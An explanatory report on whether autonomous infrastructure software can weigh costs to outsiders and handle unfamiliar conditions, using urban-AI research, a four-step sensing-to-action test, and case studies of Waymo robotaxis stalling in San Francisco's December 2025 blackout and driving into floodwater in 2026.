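# Can autonomous infrastructure AI account for costs to others and for conditions outside its training data?

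## What the question asks

Infrastructure AI is software that makes or directly shapes operating decisions for transport, power, water, buildings or city services. Examples include a program that resets the water temperature in an office tower's chillers every five minutes and a demand forecast that a grid operator uses to decide how many power stations to start. Cities and building owners are handing such decisions to software, which raises two concerns. Software built to cut its owner's costs may shift costs onto people the owner doesn't answer to, and any software trained on past records will eventually encounter conditions those records don't include.

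The two doubts are separate. A drainage controller could protect its own district from a storm unlike any in its training data, yet flood the next district. Another could account for all the harm it causes others in ordinary weather, but fail in snow because it was never trained on it. In a crisis, the two problems tend to occur together, as they did when the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 stalled robotaxis.

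### The autonomous city

This might lead to what the geographer Cugurullo (2020), in *Urban Artificial Intelligence*, called the "autonomous city", where cars, robots and city-wide management platforms increasingly take over roles that people used to hold. He used "urban AI" to mean artefacts that gather information about a city, interpret it and act towards pre-set goals without supervision, even when some information is missing.

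Cugurullo's evidence came from Masdar City, a planned settlement in Abu Dhabi that has run two kinds of driverless vehicle. The older pods, dating from 2009, follow a line of sensors in the floor of an underground level and detect nothing else. When Cugurullo asked a manager what would happen if he stepped in front of one, the manager said it would run him over. The planners walled off the level, which makes the pods safe by keeping anything unfamiliar out of their surroundings. A shuttle with cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) followed about ten years later. It runs on open streets among pedestrians and, according to Cugurullo, picks its own route. He calls the pods automation and the shuttle autonomy, but he cites the manufacturer for what the shuttle can do, so the contrast may be less sharp than he suggests. He expects AI's greatest limits to show in "spaces of uncertainty", where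 nobody can keep the unfamiliar out.

Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to government in *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities*. In the "smart city" of the 2000s and 2010s, officials made decisions using sensor data displayed on a dashboard. Under what they call AI urbanism, software makes some of the decisions itself. They worry that an AI such as ChatGPT can produce a detailed account "without grasping its meaning", and that its choices still carry moral weight. An essay in The Conversation from the same research project adds that people are choosing to hand over these decisions, so AI is not slipping out of control.

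An outsider can check whether a given fact changes a decision, and the same check works on a float valve, a human dispatcher or a neural network. It is harder to check whether a machine understands what the fact means. Understanding is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. A float valve keeps a cistern from overflowing without understanding water, and a dispatcher who knows exactly what a dry tap means may still leave it dry if his employer rewards him only for low pumping costs.

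Caprotti, Cugurullo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why does urban Artificial Intelligence (AI) matter for urban studies?* that developers try to "smooth out" the city for their machines and treat pedestrians' unpredictable behaviour as a problem to correct. Masdar's wall is a smaller example of this approach. They add that because each system depends on wider networks, a regulator who examines systems one at a time will miss their combined effects.

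These are conceptual papers, with one case study among them, and none of them measures performance. They also don't claim that the autonomous city has arrived. Cugurullo, Barns, Del Casino and colleagues (2023) write in *The governance of artificial intelligence in the "autonomous city"* that completely autonomous cities "might be far away", but that the problems they pose are already here.

### The case for handing over

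Caprotti and colleagues, who are sceptics, report that proponents promise fewer human errors, relief from dangerous or monotonous work, and control of networks too complicated for a person to optimise. Public bodies make a more modest case. Nine security agencies from seven countries back *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC (the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies) for owners of the equipment that runs systems such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic flow. NSA (2025), one of the co-signing agencies, announced the guidance on 3 December 2025. They think AI can raise efficiency, improve decisions and save money. They illustrate this with a fictional operator whose targets, which are not measured results, are 30 days' warning of generator failures, a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in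 maintenance costs.

Still, the example suggests the best argument for delegation, which is that refusing it can also harm outsiders. If the night shift misses a failing generator that software would have caught, people lose power because of a staffing decision they had no say in. Software can also read a thousand sensors at three in the morning, including some that measure conditions for the neighbours.

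The same guidance warns, however, that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and to ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

### Terms

Software that runs a town's water pumps can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its *objective* is the quantity its designers build or train it to maximise or minimise, here the electricity bill. A *constraint* is a limit it must respect even if the objective suffers, such as a minimum reservoir level. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and that the decision-maker does not count, such as noise that keeps a street awake when the pumps run at night on cheap electricity. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial which actions earn the most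 reward. If the designers use this method, the software might try thousands of pumping schedules in a simulator and learn to choose those with the lowest bills. The noise will not affect which schedules it learns to choose unless somebody includes it in the reward.

If the town's largest factory closes and demand follows a new daily pattern, the station faces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions that produced its training data and those it now operates in. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about the slow form of this, which they call model drift. *Out-of-distribution* describes a single input or situation unlike those in the training data, such as pressure readings from a burst main when the records contain no bursts. A hard frost in a town that has never had one is *locally unprecedented*, meaning new to that place, though the supplier may have also trained the model on data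 from colder towns. A *fallback* is what a system does when it detects that it cannot operate normally. For example, the station might hold its pumps at a fixed speed and page an engineer.

Two terms come mainly from work on automated vehicles. The *operating domain* is the set of places, weather and other conditions in which a company or regulator permits a system to run. A shuttle's operating domain might be campus roads in daylight. In *remote assistance*, people at a distance respond to queries from an automated vehicle without driving it. For example, a remote assistant might tell a stopped taxi which side of the roadworks is open, and the taxi then steers itself through.

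*Autonomy*, finally, is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each decision. A signal controller that changes its own green times is more autonomous than one that proposes timings for an engineer to approve. For Cugurullo, an autonomous machine must also work out what to do in open surroundings. A Masdar pod, his own example, is highly autonomous in the first sense because nobody approves its movements one by one, but it has no intelligence.

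### Who approves the decision

Software can operate with three levels of involvement from the person responsible. With *advice*, the software produces a forecast or proposal and a person acts on it. Under *supervised control*, the software issues commands, but a person approves each one or watches with the time and means to stop it. Under *unsupervised control*, the commands take effect before anyone has reviewed them.

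Engineers have drawn finer scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea equipment. PetroWiki, an oil-industry reference site, gives a revised version with eight steps. From the second step to the fourth, the computer suggests and the human chooses. At the fifth it acts if the human approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the human objects. At the seventh it acts and then reports, and at the eighth it does everything alone. Nominally, supervision ends after the sixth step. But the right to object is useful only if the human has enough time to use it, and CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Approval can also be a formality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks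 systems by the user's role, from operator to observer, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at its second-highest level of autonomy.

Most of the AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC describe are advisory. Predictive models flag early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance and recommend settings to operators, while language models are mostly used in business offices. The exceptions at plant level are small, such as controllers that run a lightweight model to balance loads or hold a known safe state. The guidance mixes established uses with potential ones, so it gives only a rough picture of the systems in service. Robotaxis are much more autonomous. No one approves each steering decision, though the company limits where the car may go and staff can answer queries from the car. Some city traffic platforms also set signals directly.

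Papers disagree on whether fully autonomous AI exists. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* had already placed two research systems at its top level, where the user has only activity logs and an off switch. The disagreement is mostly about how to define full autonomy. For infrastructure, it is more useful to ask who could have stopped a particular decision, and how quickly.

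### A test in four steps

Any of these systems, when a relevant fact turns up, has to get through the same sequence:

1. Does it sense the fact? Some sensor or data feed must carry it.
2. Does it recognise that the fact matters? The software must treat the situation differently from an ordinary one, whether or not it understands anything.
3. Does it give the fact weight in the decision, enough to change the choice?
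4. Does it act suitably?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They wanted to decide which functions to automate. The four questions above follow much the same order and are meant to show where a fact gets lost.

In a hypothetical office building, a controller can cool the rooms with evaporative towers, which consume mains water, or with dry coolers, which use more electricity. It must minimise running costs while keeping every room at or below 24°C. One hot afternoon, a water main bursts and taps in the neighbouring flats run dry, but the building keeps drawing water.

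If the building has no pressure gauge and no data feed from the water company, the failure is at the first step. The controller's log for that afternoon looks like the log for any other hot day, so more sophisticated software would not have helped.

Suppose a gauge correctly shows a quarter of the usual pressure, but the software classes the reading as a sensor fault and substitutes yesterday's average. This is a failure of recognition, since the log contains both the reading and evidence that the software discarded it.

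The software might instead label the event correctly as a district shortage but keep using wet cooling, because wet cooling costs $40 an hour and dry cooling costs $65. Suppose the wet towers draw 6 cubic metres an hour and the designers add a penalty of $p$ dollars per cubic metre during shortages. The controller switches to dry cooling only when $40 + 6p > 65$, which requires a penalty above roughly $4.17. If the designers set it at $2, they can truthfully claim that their system counts the cost to the neighbours, but the system will keep using wet cooling and the neighbours will still have no water.

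In the last version, the penalty is high enough that the controller stops using the wet towers, but it does so by shutting down all cooling, including in the room that holds a clinic's medicines. It senses, recognises and weighs the shortage but still causes harm, because nobody has given it a graded fallback.

A neighbour with a dry tap could not tell whether a gauge was missing or a penalty was set too low. The logs could show which it was, and so whether the system needs a sensor, a better model, a larger penalty or hard limit, or a safer set of actions. A system can also produce a good outcome without passing the test. A fixed cap on water use would have spared the neighbours some of the harm without the system recognising it, just as the wall at Masdar protects people whom the pods cannot detect. Such protection lasts only as long as the cap or the wall fits the circumstances.

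### Two kinds of novelty, two kinds of externality

Novelty can be a new value of a known variable or a new kind of situation. If the temperature reaches 46°C in a city whose record was 42°C, a simple range check can flag the reading, but relationships the software learned at 35°C may no longer hold. For a new kind of situation, the software may have no variable. When police close a street for a funeral procession, for example, every individual reading (speed, distance, brightness) falls within its normal range, but the combination means something that never appeared in the training data. Novelty detectors, which score how unlike the training data an input is, should catch the heat more easily than the procession.

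Externalities also come in two kinds. One system can harm outsiders by itself, as the office tower did, or many systems can jointly cause harm that none would cause alone. Suppose 2,000 homes have controllers that switch on a 3-kilowatt air conditioner when the cheap tariff begins. Together they add 6 megawatts within a minute or so, and if the local substation has only 4 megawatts to spare, it trips. Each controller's share is negligible, no sensor in any home shows the total, and the substation would still trip if a single household held back. Here the four-step test can fail at the first step in every home even though no controller is badly made, which supports Caprotti and colleagues' objection to examining systems one at a time. The remedy has to be shared, such as staggered start times or a signal from the grid.

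### Compared with what

No operator senses everything or accounts for every cost to others, so an AI's failure on the test does not by itself show that a city should have left the decision to people. The AI should be compared, under the same conditions, with the people and conventional automation that would otherwise do the job. Cugurullo cites the autonomous Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she crossed the road with a bike, away from the crosswalk. The crash shows that the car could not handle that situation, but a judgement on delegation requires knowing how often both autonomous cars and human drivers fail in similar ones.

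Conventional automation is often a stronger alternative to AI than a human operator is. It is easier to inspect than AI, and CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to consider whether an established capability would meet their needs before they turn to AI. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. For a city deciding whether to install AI, the right human comparison is therefore an operator practised in running the plant without it. After the AI has run for a decade, though, the person who takes over in an emergency may have hardly ever run the plant by hand.

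## San Francisco's 2025 blackout and the stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across roughly a third of the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets. By early evening, some of them were standing at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Others had stopped in the middle of an intersection, and Fortune (2025) reported that other cars had to swerve around them.

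Waymo's driving software is learned AI, and it could already recognise a dark signal and apply the right traffic rule. As a precaution, the company had also built in a step where a car sometimes requests a person's confirmation before proceeding and waits for the reply. This step caused the trouble that evening because too many cars sent requests at once.

### From noon to 5:55 PM

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry passengers in driverless cars, asked Waymo about the blackout. In its response of 30 January, Waymo (2026) says the first traffic signals went dark at noon. For about five hours, by its account, the cars crossed junctions with dark signals without notable trouble. At about 3 PM, staff began to call some cars back, but only because Waymo's own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above normal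 and replies slowed, so some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

City officials remember the problems starting earlier. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. She may have been thinking of the evening, when the gridlock set in, or Waymo may have missed trouble that didn't show up in its request volumes. Hourly figures would settle the matter, but the company gave none.

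At a dark traffic signal, a Waymo car follows the rule for a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases, it also sends a request to a remote assistant. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant can indicate the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds. The car waits until the reply comes, and Waymo mentions no time limit.

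Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment. Its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, described them as effective in smaller outages. That makes sense, because if only one junction loses power, few cars reach it in any given minute, so an assistant is free to answer each request and the traffic behind is delayed by only a few seconds.

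On the four-step test, each car sensed and recognised the dark signal but missed that signals were out across much of the city and that many other cars were sending the same request. A single car's cameras could not show this. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that a long wait or the traffic building up behind a car made it more likely to proceed.

### What the 1,593 stops measure

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more, or just under 4% of stoppages. Waymo's stoppage count includes some cars that had already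 parked out of the way of traffic.

SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops in the filing. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so they stopped nearly twice each on average.

Some of the stops also happened away from dark signals. Waymo says that the total includes cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle in front, and that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure the car needed the help it got. So 1,593 is best read as an upper limit on the number of stalls of two minutes or more that the confirmation check caused.

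The figure also excludes cars that block a junction for less than two minutes, and it counts a half-hour stop the same as a two-minute one. The 96% likewise includes every car that eventually drove away, however long that took. When supervisors asked how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, which would matter more to an ambulance crew than the number of stops, Waymo's representatives declined to say.

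Waymo emphasizes that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, there would have been more than four crossings for each stop. This is good evidence that the cars can handle a dark signal, but much weaker evidence about the hour after 5 PM, because the figure covers the whole day, including the long stretch when the assistants were keeping up. Waymo hasn't said how many of the crossings involved a request to the assistants.

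Waymo was slow to release even this much. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, its representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances". According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, he refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed both, but it reserved the right to keep the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential.

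### Seventy assistants, ninety requests a minute

An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. A company runs 2,000 robotaxis and employs 70 remote assistants, each of whom can answer one request a minute. (At the March hearing, Waymo put its own remote assistants at about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The request rates are made up.) On a normal evening, the cars send 40 requests a minute and get their answers almost at once. Then the signals fail and the rate rises to 90 a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension on 20 December, it has reached

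$$(90 - 70) \times 55 = 1{,}100 \text{ requests.}$$

A car that joins the queue at that point waits $1{,}100 / 70 \approx 16$ minutes, up from seconds, although the request rate has only slightly more than doubled. If the rate had risen only to 60, hardly anyone would have noticed.

The example leaves out the fact that a waiting car sends no further requests, because it doesn't reach the next junction. The backlog therefore can't exceed the number of cars. With 829 cars in the area, Waymo's queue there could not have reached 1,100. This limit doesn't help other road users, because the queue reaches it only when every car has stopped.

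It also assumes that every answer frees a car. If an assistant clears a car that is stuck behind another one, that car still can't move until the one in front does. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that some cars may need unblocking before others, which is hard to arrange if the company treats each car as independent. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law-review article, gives an everyday example, a ride in a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because the Waymo beside it didn't make room.

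That assumption of independence also makes 70 assistants look like plenty. In the invented fleet of $n = 2{,}000$ cars, each car asks for help in a given minute with probability $p = 0.02$, which gives the average of 40 requests. If the cars' requests have nothing to do with one another, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{2{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 6.3.$$

Seventy requests in a minute would then be almost five standard deviations above the average. Such a minute would be very rare, and the staff would catch up in the next one.

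Now suppose there is a small correlation $\rho$ between any two cars, because they sometimes meet the same problem at the same time. The standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}.$$

With $\rho = 0.02$, the standard deviation rises to about 40, so 70 requests is less than one standard deviation above the average. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by watching two cars, but across 2,000 cars it multiplies the standard deviation by more than six. The increase comes from occasional hours when a large part of the fleet needs help at once.

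Each car's caution makes sense if the others carry on as usual. When they all hesitate for the same reason, each one takes up human help that the others need. Human taxi drivers also hesitate at dark junctions, but each can use their own judgement. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected by the outage, but Smart Cities Dive pointed out that those cars had human drivers on board. His remark is therefore no evidence that Tesla's software would have coped better. If anything, it illustrates the advantage of each car having its own person to resolve doubts.

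### Who waited

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. At 5:46 PM, nine minutes before Waymo suspended its service, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire on Grant Avenue. He kept sending locations for the next three hours, according to Mass Transit (2026).

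Waymo wrote in its filing that it could not speculate about the first responders' experience and that it knew of two cars they had moved by hand. At the hearing, Carroll said her department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold. City crews became "a default roadside assistance", she said, which risked delaying their response to life-and-death calls. Smith says first responders are effectively subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles.

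*Fast Company* later examined hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, adds that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Calls to 911 rose by 40%, and dispatchers spent almost three hours on the line to Waymo. A blackout would probably bring more emergency calls in a city without robotaxis too, so the 40% rise doesn't measure the cars' effect, but it did leave dispatchers with less time to spare for Waymo.

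The same records also show a steadier burden on the city. San Francisco's bus drivers logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the city's emergency department records dozens of incidents a month. Futurism's *Beta Tested*, which summarises an earlier *Fast Company* report, puts the average length of the transport agency's calls to Waymo about stalled cars at about 20 minutes. In the Futurism article, Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh such burdens, but that people have to recognise them.

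Some of the disruption on 20 December came from a protocol that people had chosen, which better software in the cars would not have changed. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told supervisors that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That aim was reasonable, since the alternative was to put passengers out on dark streets, and Waymo told Smart Cities Dive that most of the trips under way were completed. But the protocol, as Cooper described it, accounts for the passengers and not for the people stuck behind them. One of them, rideshare driver Joseph Augusto, testified that he had sat in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo with no driver to talk to.

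### Is a stopped car a safe car?

Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a vehicle that can't finish its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, roughly a stable stop that keeps the risk of a crash low. A level 4 system must be able to do this without a human, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when prompted.

The standard doesn't set a minimum for how good the stop has to be, and Smith had been pushing for one for four years before the blackout. He counts a car awaiting remote assistance as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it just pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. The label matters because a level 3 system needs somebody ready to step in, and on the evening of 20 December the people who were supposed to be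 ready had a queue of requests.

Waymo says its cars wait to avoid entering a junction when they shouldn't. This is a strong defence, because a collision at a dark junction can kill someone, while a blocked lane usually delays people by a few minutes. At the hearing, a company representative cited an 88% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers in San Francisco. That is Waymo's own comparison, and a crash rate doesn't count delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. Still, a city that cares about costs to others should also want fewer serious crashes.

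A floor would also be harder to meet than it sounds. To get out of the lane, the car has to move, perhaps through the very junction it is unsure about, and in a traffic jam there may be no free space at the kerb. A workable version might rank the options, so that the car stops at the kerb if it can, in the lane if it can't, and inside a junction only as a last resort. Even then, whether a stop is safe depends on facts the car may not have, such as how many other cars have stopped nearby. A car stopped in one of three lanes is a nuisance if it is alone, but it will help block a fire truck if it is one of seven across the whole road.

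The critics also disagree about what went wrong. Smith offered three guesses before Waymo explained the failure. The outage might have cut the wireless link to the cars. The assistants might have reached the cars but recommended nothing that the software would accept. Or the company might have sorted and assigned requests badly once they exceeded its capacity, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later described a backlog, which supports the third guess, or at least a simple shortage of assistants. Its account does not indicate either of the first two problems.

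Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, blames the remote operation. She argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that people are there for when the system doesn't respond as it should, so the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure they have a backup for catastrophic failures. More staff would have helped that evening. In the invented example, 20 extra assistants would have prevented the backlog, but they would have had nothing to do on almost every other day of the year, which is presumably why a company doesn't keep them unless it has to.

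In the same article, Koopman said that if a company gets a blackout wrong, regulators are "derelict" unless they require some proof that it will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could take out the phone network as well as the traffic signals, and then even a thousand remote assistants would be unable to help.

Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking should address. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's testimony a month later, when he called the company's delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable". The company's case depends largely on how much its fixes cover.

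### Recognition moves to the fleet

Waymo describes two main changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about non-functioning signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there use that context to cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests.

Both rely on the company to recognize the outage, because it sees all the requests, while a single car can't tell a broken signal from a broken grid. In the invented example, the backlog reaches 100 after five minutes, and an alert at that point would give staff time to act while the wait is still under two minutes. If they mark the region by the tenth minute and requests fall to 30 a minute, the assistants reduce the queue by 40 a minute and clear its 200 requests in five minutes. If they mark it only in the 55th minute, clearing the queue takes nearly half an hour. The cars don't need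 to become certain for the queue to stop growing, because cutting requests from 90 a minute to 70, a 22% reduction, is enough.

The changes also make the cars depend on a regional label, which changes the behaviour of every car in the area at once, whereas the old check applied caution one car at a time. If someone draws the region too large, cars will be more decisive at junctions where the signals still work or where a police officer is directing traffic. If the label can't reach the cars because the network is down, they may go back to asking for help that can't arrive. An alert that goes off too easily would also cause problems.

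A more serious limit is that the alert looks for only one cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and robotaxis stalled in travel lanes again. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reported that this happened despite advance planning and a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage the traffic. Public shuttle buses got stuck in the same jam, some vehicles reportedly ran out of battery, and some removals took three to four hours because the tow trucks couldn't get through. The date of the fireworks was known in advance, but the signals had power, so a count of requests about dark signals would have shown nothing unusual.

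Waymo can act earlier when it expects trouble. It reduced its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), though two cars still got stuck in or near the flooding. Shrinking the fleet is a crude measure, but it works whatever causes the confusion, because fewer cars send fewer requests and block fewer lanes.

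Waymo also told supervisors that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a kind of triage for operational problems, which is close to what Smith had asked for. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or when its capacity would increase. The ratio matters more as the company grows. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time of the blackout and, according to GSMinfo, over 4,000 a year later.

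### What regulators have done

San Francisco had to deal with the stalled robotaxis but has no power over their permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the CPUC hold full authority over autonomous vehicles in California, so cities can't approve, refuse or adapt a service, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). In August 2026, the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand in San Diego and other parts of the state.

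The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026 that took effect on 1 July. They implement a 2024 law, so the blackout didn't prompt them, but several are closely relevant to it. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. They must also be able to clear their cars from a designated emergency area within two minutes of being told to. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, adds that the DMV can now limit where, how fast and in what conditions a fleet runs. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the DMV then reviews.

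Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the March hearing, compared the 30 seconds in the law with the 50-minute hold time he had just heard about. The rule directly addresses that hold time, but not the queue between the cars and the remote assistants. A state bill, SB 1246, would come closer to addressing that queue by limiting how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor. The invented company has about 29 cars per assistant. A cap of 20 would force it to employ 100 assistants, enough to handle 90 requests a minute, but a regulator who based the cap on ordinary days would probably choose a looser one.

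Federal regulators have so far focused on emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to the major developers about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and planned to meet the companies by the end of the month. Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed a federal bill that would require driverless cars to perform better in emergencies.

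Lurie, who championed Waymo when he took office, now supports that bill. In a letter to California's transportation secretary that July, he asked the state to make companies clear disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and show through testing that they can withstand major surges in traffic. "Prove it before you deploy it," he wrote, roughly what Koopman had asked for after the blackout.

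The toughest action since then came in November 2026, when the DMV banned Waymo from every freeway in California after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The order cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Land Line, *California to Waymo*, 2026), but it lets the service keep running on surface streets, where the cars had stalled in the blackout. Waymo still has to report its stoppages to the CPUC, but Hatlestad complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026) that the company has redacted how long they last and where its cars stop away from the curb. Without that information, residents can't check whether its cars now clear a junction faster than they did in December 2025.

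## Robotaxis on flooded roads in 2026

Four months after Waymo's cars stopped unnecessarily at junctions during the San Francisco blackout, one of the company's cars in San Antonio, Texas, failed to stop when it should have.

### San Antonio, 20 April

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall form it sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo says an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The form leaves out the city and what happened next. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and no one was injured.

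On the four-step test, the car sensed the water and recognised that it might be too deep to cross. It slowed down, so the hazard had some weight in the decision, but the action was still wrong. Perhaps the software compared stopping with driving on and gave the flood too little weight, as in the case of the office tower with the $2 penalty. Or perhaps it had no instruction to stop for water on a fast road. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form.

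### Why software might slow but not stop

Waymo hasn't explained the behaviour publicly, so what follows is a guess at how a sensible design could produce it. A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. Most water on roads is shallow, and some detections are probably false, because a wet surface can look like standing water. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle or a false alarm.

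Suppose that driving into impassable water is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily on a fast road. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds about 1%. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of impassable patches of water and, by mistake, 2% of passable ones. If a fraction $q$ of all patches is impassable, the chance that a flagged patch really is impassable is

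$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.02\,(1-q)}.$$

In ordinary rain, $q$ might be 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives about 0.45%, so the car should slow down and carry on. In a flash flood, $q$ might be 1 in 20. With the same detector output, the formula then gives about 70%, so the car should stop.

If engineers tuned the car's response in ordinary rain, it would fail in a flood even with a detector that worked as designed. A better detector would help, and so would giving the car information about the kind of storm it is in.

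### The recall

Waymo imposed extra restrictions on the day of the accident, decided on 24 April to issue a recall, and filed it on 30 April. The recall covers all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on when its cars may run and changed the maps of where they may go, to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) calls this a software update that addressed the issue. The recall form, however, describes no change in how a car assesses water or in what it does after detecting it. A car that encountered the same flood despite the new limits could presumably make the same mistake.

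In December 2025, a few days after the blackout, Waymo had already paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported.

Waymo could narrow the domain for every car within a day, without working out why the software had failed. Doing so also keeps cars out of other people's way, whereas a car that correctly stops at the water may still block the road. But somebody has to know about the flood before the car gets there. The wall at Masdar works because the pods' track stays in one place, while floodwater can appear on a street that was dry an hour earlier.

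### Atlanta, one month later

On 20 May, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta during rush hour. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) describes a Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water up to its headlights. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said its car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's internal triggers could take effect.

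This explains why an official alert didn't help, but it is less convincing about the internal triggers. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that those alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* says the car on North Avenue got stuck at around 6 PM. A weather station in the nearby Old Fourth Ward recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain between 3:50 and 5:50 PM. If both times are right, nearly all of that rain had fallen before the car got stuck. Waymo may not have had that station's readings, but it had cars driving in the rain.

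One of them was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper. Her car got stuck three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The first stop was already evidence that streets were flooding. With a fleet-wide alert for water, similar to the one it built for dark traffic signals, Waymo could have used that evidence to hold back other cars and perhaps to end her ride somewhere dry.

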